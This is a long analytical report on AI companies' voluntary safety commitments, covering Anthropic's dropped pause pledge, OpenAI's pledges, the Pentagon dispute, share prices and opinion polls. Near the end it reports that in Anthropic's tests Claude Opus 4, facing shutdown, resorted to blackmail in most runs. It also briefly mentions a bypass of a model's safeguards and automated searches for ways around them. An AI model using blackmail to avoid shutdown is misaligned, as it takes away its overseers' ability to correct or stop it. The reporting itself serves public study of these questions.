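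Other critics do not want Anthropic to follow a policy it no longer believes in. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes that the company announced the change before it had to break the old rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the original policy unworkable. Both think Anthropic should still be accountable for making and then breaking promises that people relied on.

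Anthropic's record at Level 3 is evidence against the claim that the policy was empty. The company activated those safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that its models were dangerous enough to need them, and its early classifiers made the models more expensive to run. If Karnofsky is right that this would not have happened without the promise, then the promise changed what the company did. However, Anthropic itself describes the cost of Level 3 as reasonable, and it withdrew the pledge before facing a cost that it considered unreasonable. Cotton-Barratt's rising tax would lead one to expect a company to pay while the tax is modest and withdraw before it peaks.

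### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. In one public exchange, when a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, quoted the pledge and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

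Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's original proposal suggested that companies include an escape clause in case reckless rivals pressed ahead. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic's pledge was conditional in principle, because it included an escape clause. But they say the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it.

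Some of the best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement. He had little to gain by admitting that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements at the time, made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

The first version of the policy supports him. Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting it, since the board had the power to do so. But a reader in 2023 would have expected incremental changes, with a major loosening only in response to something like a rogue state. In its footnote, the company had rejected ordinary commercial competition as an excuse.

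For about a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that people inside Anthropic knew the company might drop. Karnofsky began pressing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas says that staff had access to early discussion of something similar a month earlier. Yet the version of the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025 still opened with the unqualified commitment. Some of those outsiders were deciding whether to work there, and Thomas concedes that the policy played some role in recruitment.

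### Is an honest retreat better than an empty promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which it thought would harm safety by letting others overtake it. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and published more about the risks. They prefer the third option, particularly because the Risk Reports cover some unreleased models.

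Williams and Freund's conclusion depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a fair chance that it would have, the public lost more. They acknowledge that the old pledge raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a Risk Report is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's withdrawal without its added openness. They suggest that Anthropic could still have made some promises alone, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

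Anthropic has met some of those goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research into unconventional forms of security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months before its target date. The system was meant to match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards.

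These results suggest that non-binding goals can produce useful work. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, and it judged the results itself. None of the completed goals required a sacrifice comparable to a long pause.

### OpenAI's two promises

OpenAI responded differently to the same competitive problem. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it kept its required safeguards but said it might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

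These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because OpenAI promised to remain safer than the developer that provoked the change. But if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be safer. The main limit would then be OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI would decide whether it had kept that promise.

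OpenAI had made an earlier promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. It announced a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

The phrase "to date" limits the pledge to a fixed amount of computing. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

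Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing how OpenAI divided its computing power. Anthropic at least rewrote its pledge openly and gave reasons, while the public learned of OpenAI's reported shortfall from a departing researcher and the press.

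### How well do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Two companies are a small sample. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded sixteen companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the United States government, starting in July 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. They used a detailed scoring scheme, based on the commitments, to grade what each company had publicly disclosed.

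OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A low score may reflect secrecy as well as neglect, because a company that did the work but told nobody would get no credit. Secrecy is especially likely for security, where disclosure can help attackers. The study therefore measures how much compliance the public can confirm, and actual compliance was probably higher. Still, none of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing a model. If outsiders can confirm only about half of what companies promised when the promises were fairly easy to keep, they have little reason to trust a harder one without evidence.

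Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance with its policy after the first year. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Version 3.0 of the policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

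### What did withdrawal cost Anthropic?

Political scientists have studied broken promises mostly in international crises. James Fearon argued in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home. He called this an audience cost. The prospect of it makes the threat credible, because a leader who is bluffing has more to lose by speaking publicly.

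Later survey experiments support part of the theory. Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and backed down than of one who never made the threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that this disapproval was weaker when the president said new information justified the change.

A safety commitment could work the same way. If breaking it would cost a company more than keeping it, the company will keep it even when nobody can force it to. For AI developers, the cost of breaking it would have to be high. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion in revenue in a single quarter. If public disapproval were the only penalty for skipping the delay, it would have to cost Anthropic a similar amount to make the delay worthwhile.

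Anthropic's overall results show no sign of a penalty on that scale. Its revenue was still growing rapidly in the third quarter of 2026. Investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, and at about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The fall came nine months after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal probably didn't cause it.

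These figures don't rule out that the withdrawal hurt Anthropic. The company might have grown faster if it had kept the pledge, and rapid growth could easily hide the loss of some customers or recruits. Anthropic also won praise around the same time for standing up to the US Department of War, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the withdrawal. Companies are most likely to withdraw promises when they expect little harm to themselves, so the observed cases may understate how much withdrawal would usually hurt a company.

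However, the commercial penalty is likely to be small. Customers and investors can hurt an AI company most, but many of them probably gained from the withdrawal, because a pause would have delayed new models and lowered profits. The strongest objections came from safety researchers and writers, who have little power over Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also gave reasons for changing course, which tends to soften disapproval in the experiments.

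Employees are the exception, because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care a great deal about safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's claim that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices. Such employees can punish a company by leaving for a competitor. When Leike left OpenAI, he publicly criticised its priorities and joined Anthropic within weeks. But he had wider disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, so the computing pledge can explain only part of his departure. Anthropic may be less likely to lose employees this way, because those who find it too careless may not think any other frontier developer is better.

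Withdrawing commitments has so far most clearly damaged Anthropic's credibility among the people who follow it most closely. thezvi now treats everything in the company's scaling policy as a statement of intent and objects when employees call any of it a commitment. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that employees reassured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

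That loss of trust could matter if developers try to slow down together. In the two-developer game with an *L* of 500, a developer should pay the safety tax only if it is at least 45 per cent confident that its rival will. If Anthropic's withdrawal lowered a rival's confidence from 50 to 40 per cent, the rival would skip the tax, and Anthropic would then have reason to skip it too. The withdrawal would then harm the public as well as Anthropic.

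Criticism can also discourage companies from making promises. One reader of thezvi's article complained that the safety community was punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than it punished OpenAI for dismissing safety. If so, a company may best protect its reputation by promising very little.

### When the law enforces a company's promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a legal penalty. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

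The law makes it riskier for a company to break a promise secretly, but does much less to stop it from withdrawing one. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave detailed public reasons when it dropped its pledge, which is the kind of withdrawal the law permits.

The maximum fine is also small for the industry. Anthropic could lose about 2,600 times as much from a six-week delay. The threat of an investigation, bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine, particularly now that Anthropic is publicly traded and can be liable for misleading its investors.

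Any penalty for breaking a written promise gives companies a reason to word it loosely, and an early dispute shows how much the wording can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, Fortune reported. It argued that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

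Anthropic's policy also became harder to enforce in 2026. An inspector could have checked whether the company had the safeguards listed for a given level, but would find it much harder to judge whether it had made a "strong argument" for safety. California's law probably did not start this change, because Karnofsky began pressing for a new approach months before the law passed. Anthropic says researchers do not know enough about future models to list the right safeguards. That is plausible, but a vaguer standard also suits a company that wants to avoid legal trouble.

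Anthropic has since written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets it set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy while promising only what the law requires in the compliance framework. Its statements about the voluntary policy still cannot be materially misleading, but missing a goal does not in itself make them false.

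Legislators could limit this kind of evasion by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists the topics a developer has to cover but lets the developer decide how strict its safeguards should be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. However, they set the criteria for that judgement themselves, so a company that expects an expensive delay still has a reason to make them lenient.

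## How does announcing a safety commitment affect a company's reputation?

Anthropic seems to have lost some trust but little money by withdrawing its pledge to pause. Making a commitment and keeping it can also change a company's standing, for better or worse. The effect depends on the audience, because safety researchers, military officials, shareholders and business customers want different things from an AI developer. It also depends on whether each audience believes the company.

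### Which promises are believable?

Any company can say that it takes safety seriously, so the statement alone is weak evidence that it does. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines costly signals. These are statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. The brief describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender bears the loss.

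| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from an AI developer | Weakness as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | The penalty may be small |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Anthropic's delay of Mythos in 2026 | Publicity may repay part of the loss |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | OpenAI's monitoring of its models | The company can stop paying |
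| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them over time | Research into models that people can interpret | The work may be profitable anyway |

A high price does not make a signal informative unless an insincere company would refuse to pay it. Suppose that a delay costs a company *C* in lost revenue, and that a reputation for caution is worth *B*. A company that doesn't care about safety will delay only if *B* is more than *C*. A company that values the extra safety at *V* will delay if *B* is more than *C* − *V*. The delay therefore distinguishes them only when

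*C* − *V* < *B* < *C*

If *C* is $2.6 billion, the rough figure for Anthropic's six weeks, and *V* is $2 billion, only one of the two companies delays when a reputation for caution is worth between $0.6 billion and $2.6 billion. Below that range neither delays, and above it both do. So the more a company gains by looking careful, the less a delay of a given length reveals about its motives.

Promises of restraint are also harder to prove than threats. A government that threatens force loses nothing if the other side gives way, but a developer that promises to slow down loses time even if everyone believes the promise. A sincere company may therefore decide that it can't spare the time to prove it is sincere.

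*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the question of how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal implies. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a weak signal by this measure, since the company chooses the goals and grades itself. OpenAI's decision to abandon a model in training was harder to fake, but only OpenAI knows how valuable the model was. Embedded evaluators are probably the hardest signal to fake, because a careless company would risk exposure for as long as they stayed, though much depends on what they are allowed to publish.

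### The Pentagon dispute

A costly, credible commitment can still damage a company's standing with an audience that dislikes the commitment. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Talks broke down in February 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from the department's contracts and subcontracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.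 Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that within hours of the Pentagon's move, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic has had different results in court under each. On 27 August (the date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*), a federal district court in California largely sided with the company. It ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. It also held that the first law, a military procurement statute, requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and it found no such motive.

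On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether the determination was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. It argued that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority accepted this concern and held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required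 malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, the latest known step (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

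Seventeen former senior security officials also supported a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also argued that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. They noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos, so the exclusion may hurt the Pentagon as well.

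The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to want a supplier that won't interrupt an operation, but it could have met much of that need by buying from another company. Anthropic would then have lost a contract without being designated a security risk. The designation was much harsher, and two courts have disagreed about whether it was lawful, though neither found that Anthropic had acted with hostile intent.

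### Limits on use and limits on speed

The dispute is good evidence of what a company may lose by limiting how a customer uses its model, but much weaker evidence of what it may lose by committing to slow development. Postponing training does not restrict how the military uses a model, and the appeals court's concern about a model refusing an order does not apply to a six-week delay in release.

Anthropic itself treated the two kinds of commitment differently. Its new scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause. Three days later, Hegseth announced the designation because the company would not give up its limits on use.

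A delay might also offend a government if officials wanted the most capable model before a foreign rival had one. No government is reported to have penalised an AI developer for such a delay. But Anthropic's political troubles extend beyond the Pentagon. Trump attacked Amodei on social media in September, calling him a "perfect little angel".

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. Length is a poor measure of danger, because companies have a legal incentive to disclose anything that might later hurt shareholders. The wording matters more, because a few of the warnings report events that have already happened, though most describe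 only possible ones.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that its public positions and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences: the government might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

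Anthropic also listed its open disputes with the government, including the supply-chain case and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Some of the trouble it foresees, such as antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, has little to do with safety. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) adds that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, especially if they sell to the government. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors people might also object if it failed to take a position.

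Reputation can also be a reason to pay the safety tax, because a safety incident could damage it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation.

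In the two-developer game, *L* includes that shared damage. Insurance may not help much, because Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Anthropic acknowledged that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This matters to investors because more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and a six-week delay would take up nearly a quarter of that time. A long delay would leave the company selling ageing products while still owing at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it has committed to paying regardless of sales.

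The filing also shows how a company can present one policy differently to different audiences. thezvi thinks Anthropic used it to look like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei told the public that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead. Both accounts may be accurate, but they would leave readers with different expectations of how much the company will give up for safety.

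Shareholders who dislike a delay have few ways to stop it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. The law also requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against its stated public purpose. Investors can still sell their shares, and if enough do, the price would fall, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reducing the value of employees' shares.

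### The share price after the November delay

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent at $99, according to HuffPost Greece, which cites the Financial Times. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, the company gained roughly $100 billion in value, nearly forty times the revenue that the six-week delay might cost it in a quarter. If investors were rewarding the delay, a company with no interest in safety would also have had a strong financial reason to announce one.

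One day's movement is poor evidence of such a reward. To measure the effect of an announcement, economists usually calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Event studies estimate a share's expected return from how it normally moves with the wider market, typically using months of trading data. Anthropic had listed on 19 November, so its shares had traded for only six days before the announcement. They had also fallen sharply soon after the first day. If daily returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 per cent, the shares would rise by at least 8 per cent about one day in eight without any news.

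Investors also learned several things at once. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which may have relieved them after the summer, and he proposed laws that would also restrain Anthropic's rivals.

Anthropic's valuation has moved more clearly with its growth. Before the listing, it fell from about $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, which Yeni Şafak attributes partly to slower quarterly growth. A delay would affect growth only once the next model was late, so the rise in the share price in November doesn't show that the company gained, and a stable price wouldn't have ruled out a substantial loss.

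### Hype, doom and self-interest

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public, according to *The Deferral Trap*. The company gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences before similar models became common. Sceptics called this hype to attract investment, according to AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*.

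A company might have made that announcement whether its model was dangerous or overrated. Later evidence can help show which, because outsiders eventually use the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts the case for a cautious release because Fable, a related model, seemed so much better than its rivals. It also reports that somebody apparently bypassed Fable's protections soon after the model became public. This account supports Anthropic's claim that the models were capable, but not confidence in its safeguards. Nor does it rule out publicity as part of the decision, since a company can withhold a dangerous model for good reasons and still enjoy the attention.

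Critics who call AI companies "doomers" think they are too pessimistic about the technology, which is almost the opposite of accusing them of using its dangers for promotion. It is hard to make both charges against the same company, because the first implies that it really believes in the danger. Amodei also doesn't fit the "doomer" label well. In his November essay, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that developers can build AI safely.

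In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of exaggerating danger to obtain rules that burden its competitors. The company replied that it supported exemptions for small developers. California's SB 53, which it had endorsed, applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects start-ups, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over other large companies.

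A suspicious rival could also describe the November delay as a strategic retreat, in which a struggling company asks everyone to slow down until it recovers. Anthropic did lose ground in the third quarter, but by the end of October thezvi judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, so the company was not obviously behind when it announced the delay. A leader can also have selfish reasons to want a general slowdown, because it would preserve its lead. Since the delay applied only to Anthropic, that motive is less likely to explain the delay than the proposed legislation.

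China has described pacing as a Cold War tactic. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to preserve an American lead. But Amodei's proposals would also slow American developers, which suggests that winning is not their only purpose.

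Critics can also use a company's safety disclosures against it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page document about Claude Opus 4, which included tests set in a fictional company. The model learned that it was about to be shut down, and in 84 per cent of the tests it resorted to blackmail. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* describes how the finding caused international alarm nine months later. The prospectus had a similar reception, with headlines about human extinction.

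Such headlines often leave out that researchers designed the test to provoke bad behaviour. They also unfairly make competitors that never ran the test look safer, because those companies have no alarming results to publish. If readers judge a company that discloses a problem more harshly than one that never looked for it, publicity discourages testing. Requiring all companies to test and report would reduce this disadvantage, since readers could then compare them.

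### Does a reputation for safety attract staff?

Amodei believes that responsible practices give a company an advantage that its rivals then have to match, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In recruitment, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, but acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

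The mechanism is plausible, because a company that loses several researchers to the same rival will want to know why. But Amodei doesn't say how many candidates mentioned safety or which practices rivals adopted as a result. He hears mainly from people who accepted a job at Anthropic, who have a reason to give their new employer a flattering explanation. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, but governments were also asking for them.

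A reputation for safety can also attract employees who will later object when the company disappoints them. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in 2024, are examples. Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. His refusal was a costly signal, since somebody with only a mild complaint would probably have signed. OpenAI later stopped requiring departing employees to sign in order to keep their shares.

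A few prominent resignations can damage a company's credibility, but they don't show that it has trouble keeping staff. Anthropic, for example, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so a few departures would be a small share of its staff. To measure how a safety commitment affects hiring and retention, researchers would need to compare accepted job offers and resignations before and after it, and account for changes in pay. No company has published such figures.

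### Do customers pay for it?

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, which suggests it expects some of them to care. They may well care about safeguards that protect their own data and operations, but they would not necessarily accept an older model for six more weeks so that the developer could reduce a risk to everyone.

The clearest reaction from consumers followed the Pentagon dispute. Within days of Hegseth's announcement, Claude reached the top of Apple's US free-app chart. Some people probably downloaded it to support the company's stand, and others because it was in the news. Downloads of a free app are weak evidence of how business customers would react, and the people downloading Claude were responding to a limit on its use, not a delay.

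Anthropic gave investors a more worrying account of the dispute, warning of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide and that customers might postpone purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Two customers (widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft) account for about a fifth of its revenue, so a single buyer's opinion can matter more than that of millions of app users. Yet revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter, immediately after the designation. The company may have lost some sales because of the dispute, but if so, the growth in demand was many times larger.

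Figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, suggest that many customers will pay more for Claude. Openly available models handled more than half of the platform's text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. These customers were probably paying for performance. A survey could measure the value of safety separately by asking buyers to choose between products with different prices, abilities and safety records. No survey of that kind has shown what a developer gains or loses by delaying a model.

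### Which costs are documented?

The best-documented penalty is Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts and the litigation that followed. The exclusion resulted from a limit on how its AI could be used. The political attacks and the accusations of hype and self-interest are also on record, but nobody has shown how much business Anthropic lost because of them. Lost sales to nervous customers, selective regulation and trouble with employees' visas are still only possibilities, which Anthropic raised in a document meant to list potential risks.

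The documented downside of committing to slow development is the lost time. Amodei is the main source for the claim that such a commitment attracts recruits, and the rise in Anthropic's share price cannot show that it pleases investors. A board deciding whether to delay a model therefore has little evidence that announcing the commitment would harm the company's reputation, or that a better reputation would make up for the delay.

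## Would voters and governments accept the cost?

A company that can't count on customers or investors to compensate it for a delay has good reason to want its rivals to delay too, and governments can compel them. American voters seem willing, since large majorities tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development for safety. But pollsters have told respondents little about how long a delay might last or what people would lose. No federal law yet requires a frontier developer to slow down.

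### Safety or speed?

In 2025 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between the government keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent chose the rules, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

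Gallup's wording made caution easy to choose, because respondents only had to support keeping rules, not imposing new ones. Gallup also did not ask which rules they had in mind.

Other pollsters have worded the choice differently. Fox News put it to registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from 1,202 adults. Quinnipiac interviewed them from 24 to 27 September, according to a Korean news report (최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in the same week (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

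Two advocacy groups have also published surveys. The Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The AI Policy Institute questioned 1,228 people, and Transformer reported the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

| Pollster and date | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation | 48% ban, 18% no regulation |
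| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
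| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. The Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent in favour of an immediate pause, but only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. The surveys used different samples at different times, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely.

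A reminder about safety may also increase support for slowing down. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC were interviewing people on the same days, but Quinnipiac's answer options mentioned evaluating safety, while AP-NORC asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, while in AP-NORC's, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, a difference too large to be sampling error alone.

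The alarming incidents of summer 2026 don't explain most of this support, because Gallup and Fox News had found majorities of about 80 per cent the year before. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Polls that ask about proof are harder to interpret. In October 2025, 76 per cent of 2,000 adults said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them (Demand Progress, 2025, *AI Safety Toplines*). To most people, "prove" probably means passing demanding tests. Nobody told respondents that a formal safety guarantee for a frontier model doesn't exist, or that the wait for one could last years, so their answers are poor evidence that they would accept such a delay.

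### What happens when China or a price comes up

The Fox News poll mentioned China in its question, while the Gallup poll did not. About 80 per cent of people chose caution in both polls, but twice as many chose speed in the Fox News poll as in the Gallup poll. One explanation is that people who would otherwise be unsure choose speed when the question mentions China, though the two polls also sampled different populations.

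Many Americans want to slow AI development and also stay ahead of other countries. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, so at least 59 per cent must hold both views. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least 46 per cent must think this and also want companies to slow down or stop.

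These wishes are compatible if the United States can slow down without losing its lead, or if China slows down as well. Otherwise, people have to choose. Quinnipiac came closest to asking them to, and 81 per cent said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. But falling behind in innovation may sound much less alarming than a hostile government having the stronger military AI.

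People in these polls supported slower AI development, but the pollsters did not ask whether they would give up income or wait longer for a medical treatment to get it. Many may have assumed that the AI companies would pay, and 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. CBS News reports that Americans expect AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, which a general slowdown could postpone.

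A survey experiment could measure how much people would give up. Researchers would divide respondents at random and tell each group about a different loss, such as a six-week, one-year or five-year delay in new treatments, or an extra $100, $1,000 or $5,000 a year in tax. Comparing the groups would show how much support falls as the loss grows. A single question about "slowing down" can't show this, because someone who would accept a six-week delay gives the same answer as someone who would accept ten years.

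### How much would be worth paying?

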